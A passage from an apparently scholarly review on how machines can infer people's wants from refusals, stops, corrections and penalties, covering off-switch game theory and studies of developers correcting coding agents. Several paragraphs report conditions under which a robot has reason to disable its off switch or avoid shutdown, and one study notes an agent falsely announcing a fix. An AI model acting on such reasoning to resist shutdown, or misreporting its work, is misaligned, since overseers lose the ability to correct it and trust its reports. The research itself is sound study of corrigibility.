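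The leader can address this by deliberately varying its strategy. Bergerault and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks the strategy whose response should reveal the most about the follower's goals, updates its estimate and repeats. The leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses, so halving the loss takes about four times as many responses. They prove that no method can do much better in the hardest games. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, including methods that had access to expert play.

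The guarantee assumes that the follower responds only to the current strategy, with some noise. Someone who refuses today to get a better offer tomorrow breaks that assumption, and a dealer who tries out different offers on them is negotiating.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we couldn't infer what a person wants from their behaviour alone, even if we knew what they would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Behaviour shows only the two combined, and any reward can be paired with some planner that would produce the observed behaviour.

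Take a responder who always refuses 2 dollars of 10. Each of these descriptions fits:

- They dislike unfair offers and choose well.
- They love unfair offers and always choose what they like least.
- They want nothing, and refuse out of habit.
- They want only to perform whatever action they in fact perform.
- They want money, but anger makes them throw it away.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest description doesn't help us find the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The description "wants nothing, acts out of habit" needs little more than a list of the person's habits, so it is among the simplest available. Reversing a sensible description, so that the person has the opposite wants and pursues them backwards, adds almost nothing to its length. The description we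 would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They acknowledge that they argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem in principle, because their answers are behaviour too. To infer values from the answers, we have to assume that people mostly know what they want and report it honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on who is being irrational, and nobody seriously thinks that the stranger who refuses 2 dollars wants unfair offers but is bad at getting them.

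Reasonable people disagree, however, about the description involving anger. If someone refuses at once but would have accepted ten minutes later, the anger could be part of what they wanted or an obstacle to it. Observing more refusals won't settle which. Whoever builds the assistant has to decide, or let the owner decide, which of the owner's states of mind should count.

Designers sometimes state such assumptions openly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations and then asks for more, telling the person which feature to attend to. The designers built in the plausible assumption that the person was careful about that feature and less careful about the others, and the robot uses it to interpret the new demonstrations. An assistant could likewise ask its owner to go through a few sample offers while thinking only about whether the price is fair.

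### Changing the incentives

Payments offer a more direct way to measure what a refusal is worth. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies an outsider who watches players repeat a game and can pay them extra for particular actions. If a player prefers action A to action B, the outsider can raise the payment for B until the player switches, and the payment at that point equals how much more the player values A.

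In an invented example, a responder refuses 2 dollars but accepts when the experimenter adds a 1 dollar bonus for accepting, so refusing was worth about 3 dollars to the responder. When the proposer won't learn of a refusal, the same responder accepts without a bonus, and the experimenter would have to pay 1.50 dollars to get a refusal, so refusing is worth only 50 cents. Comparing the payments shows that about 2.50 of the 3 dollars depended on the proposer knowing. Finding out whether that part was a threat or the enforcement of a rule takes another comparison, such as testing whether it remains when the two will never meet again.

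Offering players payments can reveal only how much more they value one option than another. If a responder enjoys taking part whatever happens, that enjoyment adds the same amount to the value of accepting and of refusing, so it does not affect the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim to recover the game without determining such added amounts, which is enough to predict what the players will do.

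Raising the payment step by step can mislead when players learn from experience, because past payments still influence them. Someone who has gained from refusing for a month may keep refusing for a while after accepting has become the better choice. Zhang and colleagues solve this by treating the measurement as a contest in which the player tries to maximise the combined value of the action and the payment, while the outsider adjusts the payments to minimise it. Over many rounds, the payments settle where they cancel out the player's preferences, so the outsider can infer the value of each action from its average payment. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

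The proof covers any player who, in the long run, does about as well as they would have done by sticking to the best single action. It also requires preferences to stay the same during the measurement. Real people may not meet either condition. A responder who notices that holding out raises the bonus has a reason to hold out. A bonus can also change what an act means, as when small payments made people less willing to punish. Someone who refuses on principle may take being paid to accept as a second insult. If so, the measured price would include the amount needed to make up for that insult.

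## How reward learning turns a correction, a stop or a penalty into an estimate

An assistant has to learn its owner's preferences from what the owner does anyway, such as pushing a robot's arm aside, pressing a stop button or leaving a bad rating, because it can rarely pay the owner to reveal them. Each of these acts takes some effort, so each resembles a costly refusal or punishment on a small scale. To learn from them, the assistant needs a rule that connects the act to a goal.

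### Every signal as a choice

Reward-rational choice, the framework in which Jeon and colleagues treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, provides such a rule. It also maps each option to a course of behaviour by the robot, because a reward scores only what the robot does. Pressing a button has no score, but standing still for the next minute does. The noisy-rational rule then becomes

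P(signal) ∝ exp(β × reward of the behaviour the signal stands for)

and Bayes' rule turns the signal into an estimate of the reward. The designer has to fill in the options and the mapping for each kind of signal. Jeon and colleagues do so as follows.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour each option stands for | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push on the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position | The bent path is at least as good as the path from any other push |
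| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | Standing still from now on, or finishing the plan | Standing still is at least as good as finishing the plan |
| Reward or punishment | Reward or punish | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do | After a punishment: the expected behaviour was at least as good |

These conclusions are certain only if the person always picks the best option. If the person sometimes picks a worse one, each signal only makes its conclusion more probable.

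A correction, such as a push, carries more detail than a stop or a penalty. Many robots give way to a push without changing their objective, so they repeat the mistake next time. In work on learning from corrections, such as *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), the robot also uses the push to update its objective.

A stop gives much less information than a correction. Suppose a cleaning robot is about to cross a rug on its way to the kitchen, and its owner presses the off switch. The robot can conclude that standing still was better than the rest of the plan. It can't tell whether the problem was the rug, the noise or the kitchen, and it hasn't learned what the owner would have preferred it to do instead.

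A robot learns more from being switched off if its owner could have pushed it instead. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a grid that contained lava. In one layout, every possible correction still led through the lava, so a sensible person would switch the robot off. A learner that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the stop. But when the simulated person picked the type of signal at random, taking the unused options into account made the estimates considerably worse, so people who always use whichever signal is closest to hand would mislead such a learner.

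The basic framework leaves out how much effort the person puts into giving the signal, because the reward covers only the robot's behaviour. It therefore treats someone who ran downstairs to stop the robot the same as someone who had the switch in their hand. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that a designer could add the person's effort to the formula.

### Tests with simulated people

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used the framework to compare six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and corrections, by training systems on them in ten simulated environments. Some kinds produced behaviour as good as an expert program's in three of the environments, but in others the results were much worse than those from training on the true reward.

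All of this feedback was simulated. To produce a correction, the researchers had an expert program redo a stretch of behaviour, and they kept the new version only if it scored higher than the old one. Every correction was therefore an improvement, except in separate tests where they added noise. The study shows that a system can learn from corrections that fit the framework's assumptions, but it doesn't show that people's corrections fit them.

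Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even an unlimited supply of emergency stops leaves more possible rewards open than an unlimited supply of comparisons between any two paths. This is because a stop only provides a comparison between a path and a cut-off version of itself, so it gives information only about what lay ahead on that path. Stopping a robot that is heading for lava, for example, gives no information about mud on the other side of the room.

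With a limited number of signals, though, stops can do better than comparisons. Larian and colleagues tested learners in unfamiliar lava grids. When the signals came from randomly chosen situations, learners taught by stops made smaller errors than those taught by comparisons. The simulated teacher pressed stop just before the robot entered the lava, by far the worst possible outcome, whereas two random paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched. When an algorithm chose the most informative grids and signals, the error fell to almost zero for every type of feedback.

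The teacher in these tests knew the true reward and had no other aim. The proofs and simulations would not apply to a person who stops a robot to make a point to its manufacturer, because the stop would no longer be a comparison between two paths.

### What a machine can learn from being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses whether a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what the plan is worth to them. Being off is worth 0.

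Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the plan is worth +1, and otherwise it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 0.8, because the person allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot gains from the off switch because a stop from this person proves that the plan was bad.

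The conclusion weakens when the person makes mistakes. With β = 2, a noisy-rational person judges a plan worth +1 or −1 correctly 88 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.68, still more than the 0.6 from acting at once. If the robot is 95 per cent sure of its plan, however, acting at once is worth 0.90 and waiting only 0.83. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is better only if the robot is less sure of its plan than the person is likely to judge it correctly, which here means less than 88 per cent sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

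Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes:

value of waiting = P(good) × P(allowed if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × average loss

Under the formula, the robot's confidence in its plan isn't enough to decide whether it should act at once or wait for the person. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that its plan is worth +1, but the plan will do 10 units of harm if the robot is wrong. Acting at once is then worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Waiting is worth about 0.78, even if the person still makes mistakes 12 per cent of the time despite the higher stakes.

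For the case where the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates information from interference:

benefit of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

Here μ (mu) is the plan's expected value, and σ² (sigma squared) measures how uncertain the robot is about it. Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow the plan when its value rises slightly. Someone who presses the switch at random has a responsiveness of zero. A stop from that person is no evidence about the plan's value, so the robot can only lose by waiting.

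A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain of what people want. But a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the plan another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself.

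Later work has found further conditions. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that a robot can have a reason to avoid being switched off even by a perfectly rational person if each of them sees only part of the situation. They also cite an earlier finding by Freedman and Gleave that the original result holds only if the person loses nothing by giving feedback. Costly refusals don't meet that condition. A person who loses 0.5 by pressing the switch will rationally allow a plan worth −0.3, so the robot can't assume that a plan is good because nobody stopped it.

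Stops are also harder to interpret when they are strategic. Suppose a landlord's cleaning robot works in a shared hallway, and a tenant switches it off to press the landlord to repair the heating. The clean hallway is worth 1 to the tenant, but the pressure is worth 3. The tenant has made no mistake, and a robot that serves the tenant should stay off. But it should not infer that the tenant dislikes clean hallways, because it would then leave them dirty even after the landlord had repaired the heating. In the off-switch game, being off is always worth 0, so a robot that should stay off can also infer that its action would be bad for the person. Outside the game, that inference can be wrong even when the robot is right to obey the stop.

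### How much one stop proves

We can work out how much the robot should learn from the tenant's stop. Suppose that cleaning the hallway now is worth either +1 or −1 to the tenant, that the robot considers these equally likely, and that β is 2. If the tenant's only concern is the cleaning, the chance of a stop is

- 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 88 per cent if the cleaning is bad,
- 1 / (1 + e²) = 12 per cent if it is good.

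The ratio of the two chances is 7.4, so a stop raises the probability of "bad" from 50 to 88 per cent.

Now suppose that stopping the robot takes effort, perhaps because the switch is two floors down, so a stop is worth −0.5 to the tenant instead of 0. The chance of a stop falls to 73 per cent if the cleaning is bad and to 4.7 per cent if it is good. The effort deters both kinds of stop, but it deters a much larger share of the mistaken ones. The ratio rises to 15.4, and a stop now makes it 94 per cent probable that the cleaning is bad.

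Next, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the tenant is bargaining with the landlord and stops the robot half the time, whatever the cleaning is worth. The chance of a stop is now

- 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 66 per cent if the cleaning is bad,
- 0.7 × 0.047 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 18 per cent if it is good.

The ratio falls to 3.6, and the probability that the cleaning is bad falls to 78 per cent. This happens because bargaining adds 15 percentage points to both chances, which makes little difference to the larger one but roughly quadruples the smaller one.

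The effect becomes stronger as stopping becomes more expensive.

| Cost of stopping | Ratio if the tenant cares only about the cleaning | Ratio with a 30 per cent chance of bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 27.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 48.2 | 1.5 |

If the tenant cares only about the cleaning, a costlier stop is always stronger evidence that the cleaning was bad. If the tenant may be bargaining, a higher cost strengthens the evidence at first and then weakens it, because a very costly stop is easier to explain by a dispute over the heating than by a dirty mop. A robot that left bargaining out of its model would treat the stop at a cost of 2 as near-proof that the cleaning was bad, when it is hardly evidence at all. Cost strengthens the evidence only if the learner has the right model of the motive. The last rows of the table somewhat understate the evidence, since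 a real bargainer would also stop the robot less often as the cost rose.

When nobody stops the robot, the cost of stopping has the opposite effect and weakens the evidence. For a tenant who cares only about the cleaning, letting the robot continue favours "good" by 7.4 to 1 when stopping is free, but by only 3.5 to 1 when stopping costs 0.5.

Repeated stops add less evidence when the motive behind them stays the same. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the signals are independent once we know the reward. Two stops at a cost of 0.5 would then favour "bad" by 3.6 × 3.6, or 13 to 1. But a tenant who was bargaining on Monday is probably still bargaining on Tuesday, and if the motive stays the same, the correct ratio is only 5.9 to 1. The robot would learn more from one stop after the landlord has repaired the heating, because that stop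 can't be about the heating and so has the full ratio of 15.4 to 1.

### Corrections that no known goal explains

The robot could discount bargaining because its list of possible explanations included bargaining. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, address the harder case in which the right explanation is missing. Their robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and people push it when they dislike what it is doing. An ordinary learner interprets every push as feedback about the features it represents. If its only feature is height above the table and a person tilts the cup upright, the learner treats any accidental change in height as a request, and the arm starts to move up and down for no reason.

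Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. Their model of the person includes effort, so the robot can compare the push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the easiest push))

Effort is the squared strength of the push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person dislikes effort. In an invented example, k is 2, λ is 1, and the robot's model includes only height. One person pushes down by 2 units and sideways by 1. The effort is 4 + 1 = 5, the easiest push with the same effect on height takes an effort of 4, and the estimated β is 1. Another person pushes down by 1 and sideways by 2. The effort is again 5, but the easiest push takes an effort of only 1, so the estimated β falls to 0.25,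 and the person was probably trying to change something other than height.

The robot converts the estimate into a probability that it understands the push, and scales its learning by that probability. It learns as much as an ordinary learner would if it is sure that it understands, and doesn't change its goals if it is sure that it doesn't. In the hallway, a stop that took more effort could be stronger evidence, but this robot learns less from a push when the person's effort achieves nothing it recognises.

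Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. When they corrected something the robot's model left out, the robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than one with a fixed β, and they reported less unintended learning. When they corrected something the model included, there was no detectable difference. The method protects the robot from drawing false conclusions from a correction its model can't explain, but the robot still can't learn what the person meant by it.

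The robot can also fail to notice that it lacks the feature a person cares about. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot didn't know. From one starting position, some of the resulting paths also stayed well away from a laptop, which the robot did know about, and it concluded with high confidence that those people wanted to protect the laptop. An assistant could make the same mistake with strategic refusals if its list of motives includes envy but not threats, because envy fits a bargainer's refusals so well that the assistant would see no sign of a missing motive.

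False alarms also occur. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, the path the robot rated best dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration seemed to fit the goal poorly even though the goal was on the robot's list. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the goal correctly. More data helps when people are merely clumsy, but it helps much less when every observation fits the wrong explanation. In the laptop case, it helped somewhat because other people's paths ignored the laptop.

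### Rewards and penalties as lessons

Designers often have a learning algorithm treat people's rewards and penalties as a score to maximise, which makes sense if people use them as incentives. But people may use praise and scolding to tell a machine what to do, just as they expect even a harmless penalty to work if its message is clear.

In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues found a way to tell whether people use rewards and punishments as messages or as incentives (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*). Suppose you want a dog to walk along a path to your house, and you give it a treat for every step toward the house. A dog that understands the treats as a message will reach the house, but a dog that only wants treats will get more by walking back and forth along the path forever. Someone who uses treats as incentives should avoid creating such a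 loop, for example by punishing backward steps heavily enough.

The 39 participants watched virtual dogs take single steps on a small grid with a path, a garden and a house, and responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged which sequences of shocks, scoldings, praise and treats a dog would like overall, so the researchers could identify loops that gave a dog a net reward by the participant's own standards. Thirty-six participants created at least one such loop. One loop went up the path and back through the garden, and its average net reward was 1.20, where a single response ranged from −1 to 1. The result was almost the same when the scale offered only physical responses or only verbal ones. In later experiments, participants taught programs that learned during the teaching, and the bias towards communication remained.

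Participants meant different things by a penalty. One group of 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden, so their feedback depended on where a step landed rather than whether it was the correct move.

The meaning of a penalty also depends on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog that was already bad, alright or good at a similar task. After two rounds at its usual level, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the garden but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise), the average response to the first step of that route was +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

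This is why the framework maps a punishment to the behaviour the person expected. MacGlashan and colleagues express the idea with what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

If the bad, mediocre and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10, the mediocre route has an advantage of +6 for a bad dog, 0 for a mediocre one and −4 for a good one. The experiment only partly matched this formula, which predicts a neutral response to a dog that stays mediocre. People responded clearly negatively to such dogs, perhaps because they expected the dogs to have improved by then.

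The researchers built a learning algorithm on this idea and used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. The algorithm copes with people's habit of giving less praise once a robot has learned a behaviour. A learner that treats praise as a fixed score can process that silence as disapproval and unlearn what it was doing well.

Neither study made people pay for the punishments they gave, so the results apply more directly to ratings and scoldings than to costly penalties. They still show that the size of a penalty doesn't measure how much harm the person thinks an act did. If an owner praises a robot for a half-clean floor in January and scolds it for the same result in June, the owner may want the same thing as before but now expect the robot to do better.

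## Reading stops and corrections from people who use AI agents

People stop and correct AI agents while doing their own work, without an experimenter asking for feedback. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Coding agents provide some of the best data because logging tools can record both what the agent did and how the developer responded.

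### What each act costs and what it could mean

| What the person does | What it costs them | What it could express |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts the agent | The unfinished step and the time to give a new instruction | A wrong method, distrust of the plan, a change of mind |
| Reverts finished work | The time spent waiting for the work and reading it | A wrong result, a wrong method, a change of mind |
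| Denies a permission | A blocked step and perhaps a slower route | A boundary, distrust, a request they didn't understand |
| Abandons the session | Everything they have explained so far | Distrust, a wrong result, a task they no longer need |

Stopping or correcting an agent can take little time or money. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from open-source developers. When the agent wrote almost all the code, 100 lines that made it into the project took a median of about 13 minutes and 13 cents. A developer who throws away 100 lines therefore loses little more than the wait for another attempt, so a mild objection is enough reason to discard them.

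A boundary can reflect one person's preference or a shared rule. A developer who stops an agent from changing the main copy of the code without a review may be enforcing a team rule, in which case the agent should expect colleagues to object too. If the developer is only nervous about this agent, the refusal isn't evidence of what colleagues want.

### How often developers push back

The April 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 6,000 sessions from more than 200 projects. A language model read each message in context and sorted objections into three categories:

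- In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the work. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
- In a rejection, the user undoes or refuses the work. One user reverted changes the agent had already saved and asked for a completely different approach.
- In a failure report, the user says that the work is broken. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the same fault.

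Baumann and colleagues call these three categories pushback. They separately count interruptions, in which the user stops the agent partway through. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after 39 per cent of turns and interrupted 5 per cent. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 1.4 per cent of turns.

The pushback figure is approximate. In tests for the September 2026 release, the labelling model agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases, and on its category in 67. If a labeller gets 21 per cent of pushback messages and 21 per cent of other messages wrong, a measured rate of 39 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 31 per cent. The developers were also early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions.

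The labels don't separate an agent's mistakes from a user's changes of mind. Under the labelling instructions, both "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests" are corrections. An agent that treated every correction as evidence of a mistake would wrongly conclude that writing tests had been an error from the start. Most users kept the same goal and corrected how the agent pursued it, but in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of sessions the user mainly changed the goal.

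The timing of an interruption can help show why the user stopped the agent. In the September release, about 15 per cent of interruptions came just after the agent had finished a plan and was about to act on it, although that step makes up only 0.1 per cent of agents' actions. A user who stops the agent there is objecting to the plan, since the agent hasn't yet changed any code. What the user does next can also help explain the interruption. One user asked for a change to a text file, and the agent started installing software instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, which rules out a change of mind.

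### Refusals that leave no message

Users often reject an agent's work without saying so. In the April data, they deleted about 42 per cent of agent-written lines before saving their work to the project. Baumann and colleagues later checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form. A system that learns only from the conversation misses these deletions. However, some of them may not be complaints, because the code may have been temporary, such as a script written to find a fault.

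Abandoned sessions are even harder to study. If a developer gives up on everything the agent produced, the logging tool never publishes the session, so SWE-chat probably makes agents look more successful than they are. Interviews provide part of the missing evidence. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 16 users of conversational agents described what they did when a conversation went wrong, from repeating themselves to abandoning the agent. Ten of them complained that agents lose track of the context, and one said that fixing this took either hours of explaining or a new chat. Someone who leaves for that reason may have liked the agent's earlier work, so the agent shouldn't conclude from the departure that they disliked all of it.

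### Predicting when a user will object

An agent that could predict an objection could avoid the action or ask first. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users that have to judge when the real user would have objected. A language model extracts from a recorded session what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. The simulated user then responds to a new agent, which may act quite differently from the one in the recording.

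One of the recordings shows why the reason for a refusal matters. A developer asked for a small change to a program but rejected the agent's first edit to the code. The developer wanted the agent to create a branch first, which is a separate copy of the project where changes do no harm. An agent that learned only from the refusal would conclude that the developer didn't want the change. SWE-WhatIf records the change and the branch as two things the user wants, so the simulated user has no reason to object to the same edit on a new branch.

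Kim and colleagues tested the method on 89 sessions. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them, then scored how much of the task each completed and how many messages it needed from the simulated user. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3 per cent of comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. With three other kinds of simulated user, it won between 51 and 56 per cent, which was indistinguishable from chance. One of these worked from a script of the real user's messages. In 96 per cent of replays, it did not intervene at some point where the real user had, compared with 6 per cent for SWE-WhatIf.

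This supports modelling the reasons behind objections instead of replaying the objections. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because the model had already seen each user's objections and only had to recognise when they applied again. In about half of the replays, the simulated users asked for work that the real user never requested. The method also assumes that users accepted whatever they didn't complain about, but the deleted lines give us reason to doubt that.

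### How far one refusal reaches

Suppose an agent asks to delete an old log file and the user says no. The refusal might cover this file, every log file in this project, or log files everywhere. All three explanations predict the refusal equally well, so the refusal gives the agent no reason to change its beliefs about which one is right.

Further refusals help the agent infer the scope of a user's objection. In an example with invented numbers, the agent initially assigns a 60 per cent probability to the refusal covering only this file, 30 per cent to it covering the project and 10 per cent to it covering everything. Users refuse 90 per cent of requests within the scope of their objection and 10 per cent of those outside it.

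| What the agent has seen | This file | This project | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| A second refusal, for another log file in the project | 14% | 64% | 21% |
| A third refusal, in a different project | 5% | 24% | 71% |

The user had to refuse three times to teach the agent something that one sentence could have settled.

### Turning a correction into a rule

An agent also has to act on the corrections it remembers. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They took two months of one person's sessions with coding agents and built 19 new tasks around recurring complaints, such as leftover temporary files. Six models attempted the tasks, which together included 29 checks of whether the agent respected a preference.

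| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a standard memory system that retrieves relevant notes | 42.5% |
| The full list of the user's rules | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with stated conditions and a check on the work | 70.1% |

With the standard memory, agents still violated 57.5 per cent of the checks. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then broke it, while others put finishing the task first. The exact figures reflect one person's most persistent irritations, so they may not hold for other users, but the comparison between conditions is fair because the tasks were the same. The result also means that a user may repeat a correction because the agent failed to act on it, rather than because they feel more strongly about it than before.

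Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, turns a user's correction into a rule. It checks the user's message for a possible complaint, uses the recent conversation to identify what the complaint refers to, and works out what the user rejected and what remained acceptable. It then determines whether the requirement should last and where it applies. For example, "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" bars the agent from adding outside software while it reorganises code for that one task. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a lasting rule for the project. If the scope stays unclear, the system creates no rule.

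The system can revise a rule after later feedback, but only if the user's own words justify the change. If a user who once asked for short answers now says "be detailed this time", the system gives one long answer and keeps the rule. If the user says "from now on, be more detailed", the system replaces the rule. It removes a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back, and the user's current instructions always override stored rules.

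TellOnce also prepares a test for each rule where possible. A word limit needs only a simple count, while a rule about meaning needs a language model to judge it. For example, one user wanted the agent to keep comments that explain why an odd piece of code exists. The test passes if the agent rewords the comment but fails if the agent removes the reason. If there isn't enough evidence, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

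In tests with simulated users and three models, TellOnce broke a preference in 35 to 69 per cent of rounds on a set of office-style tasks called ClawArena, compared with 74 to 88 per cent for the best rival. On travel planning, the rates were 13 to 15 per cent for TellOnce and 16 to 37 per cent for the best rival. Task performance stayed about the same. The simulated users had fixed preferences and explained their complaints, which makes learning easier than it would be with real people. TellOnce needs the user's words to form a rule, so it learns nothing from a silent deletion or an interruption without comment. Ignoring these actions is sensible when their meaning is unclear, but it discards evidence that could at least prompt the system to ask a question.

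### What approvals and denials reveal

Many agents ask for approval before they take a risky step, which produces a history of approvals and denials. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agents do this. A single coding task can trigger dozens of requests, and people who face too many start approving them without reading. Wang and colleagues compare this with browser security warnings, which users have clicked through more than 90 per cent of the time.

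A learner should therefore give a denial much more weight than an approval. Suppose a user reads one request in ten, judges it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and approves the rest unread. The user then approves 99.5 per cent of welcome actions and 90.5 per cent of unwelcome ones, so an approval favours "welcome" by only 1.1 to 1. The user denies 9.5 per cent of unwelcome actions and 0.5 per cent of welcome ones, so a denial favours "unwelcome" by 19 to 1. About 31 approvals are needed to balance one denial. Approvals given after the user has stopped reading altogether provide no evidence, so no number of them can balance a denial.

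Someone who clicks "always allow" may only want the requests to stop, but the click gives the agent permission for every later case. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions keep widening and that agents have no principled way to narrow them. An agent could let broad permissions expire, or ask again when an action is much harder to undo than the one the user approved.

### Which feature did the user object to?

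Even when a person refuses consistently, it can be unclear what they are objecting to. If a developer rejects three changes that all add outside software and all touch the payment code, either feature could be the reason. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of explanation language models prefer in such cases.

Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user between two AI tools. The preferred tool always paired a value with a surface feature. For example, it might avoid harm and write formally, while the other put justice first and wrote informally. The test then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the harm-avoiding tool, now informal, or the justice-first tool, now formal. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value 30 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and all nine scored below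 chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value helped, but they remained below chance.

The user's choices fit both explanations, so the models made no logical error. The benchmark measures which explanation they assume when the evidence fits both, and it counts the value as the right answer. That is reasonable if a user cares more about harm than about tone, and human raters did see the values as deeper than the surface features. It would be wrong for a user who really was choosing by tone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. The result is still a good reason not to let a model silently turn a few refusals into a rule. Unlike the choices in this benchmark, a developer's correction often states which feature matters.

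### When to infer, when to ask and what to store

Whether the agent should ask depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. In the log files example, the agent thinks after one refusal that there is a 40 per cent chance that the objection covers the rest of the project. If deleting another file against the user's wishes takes 10 minutes to repair, and leaving one that the user wanted gone wastes 2 minutes, then going ahead loses 4 minutes on average and holding back loses 1.2. A question that takes half a minute is better than either. After the third refusal, the chance is 95 per cent and holding back loses only 0.1 minutes on average, so the agent should leave the files alone without asking.

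An agent can use this procedure for any refusal:

1. Comply now, even if the reason is unclear.
2. Look at what the user does next. A repeated request points to a wrong method, and a new request may mean a change of mind.
3. Infer the reason and scope if every likely explanation leads to the same next step, or if a wrong guess would cost less than a question.
4. Otherwise ask one short question, preferably about scope: "Just this file, this project, or always?"
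5. Store the refused action, the user's exact words, what the user still accepted, the scope with any exceptions, and the date. If the reason is a guess, mark it as one, so that a later refusal can overturn it.

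## When people know their refusals are training a system

When an agent stores corrections, its user has a new reason to refuse its work. A developer who would otherwise put up with leftover temporary files may reject the work so that the agent stops leaving them. The developer gives something up now to get better behaviour from the agent later, much as refusing a dealer can lead to better offers. Three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have used the ultimatum game to test whether people refuse more when they know a machine is learning from them.

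### Refusing so that an AI learns

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, ran two online experiments. In the first, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of between 1 and 6 dollars out of 10, half from an AI and half from other participants. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

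People in the training group refused more offers of 3 dollars or less, but they accepted higher offers about as often as the others. The published test statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.36 standard deviations in how often the two groups accepted low offers.

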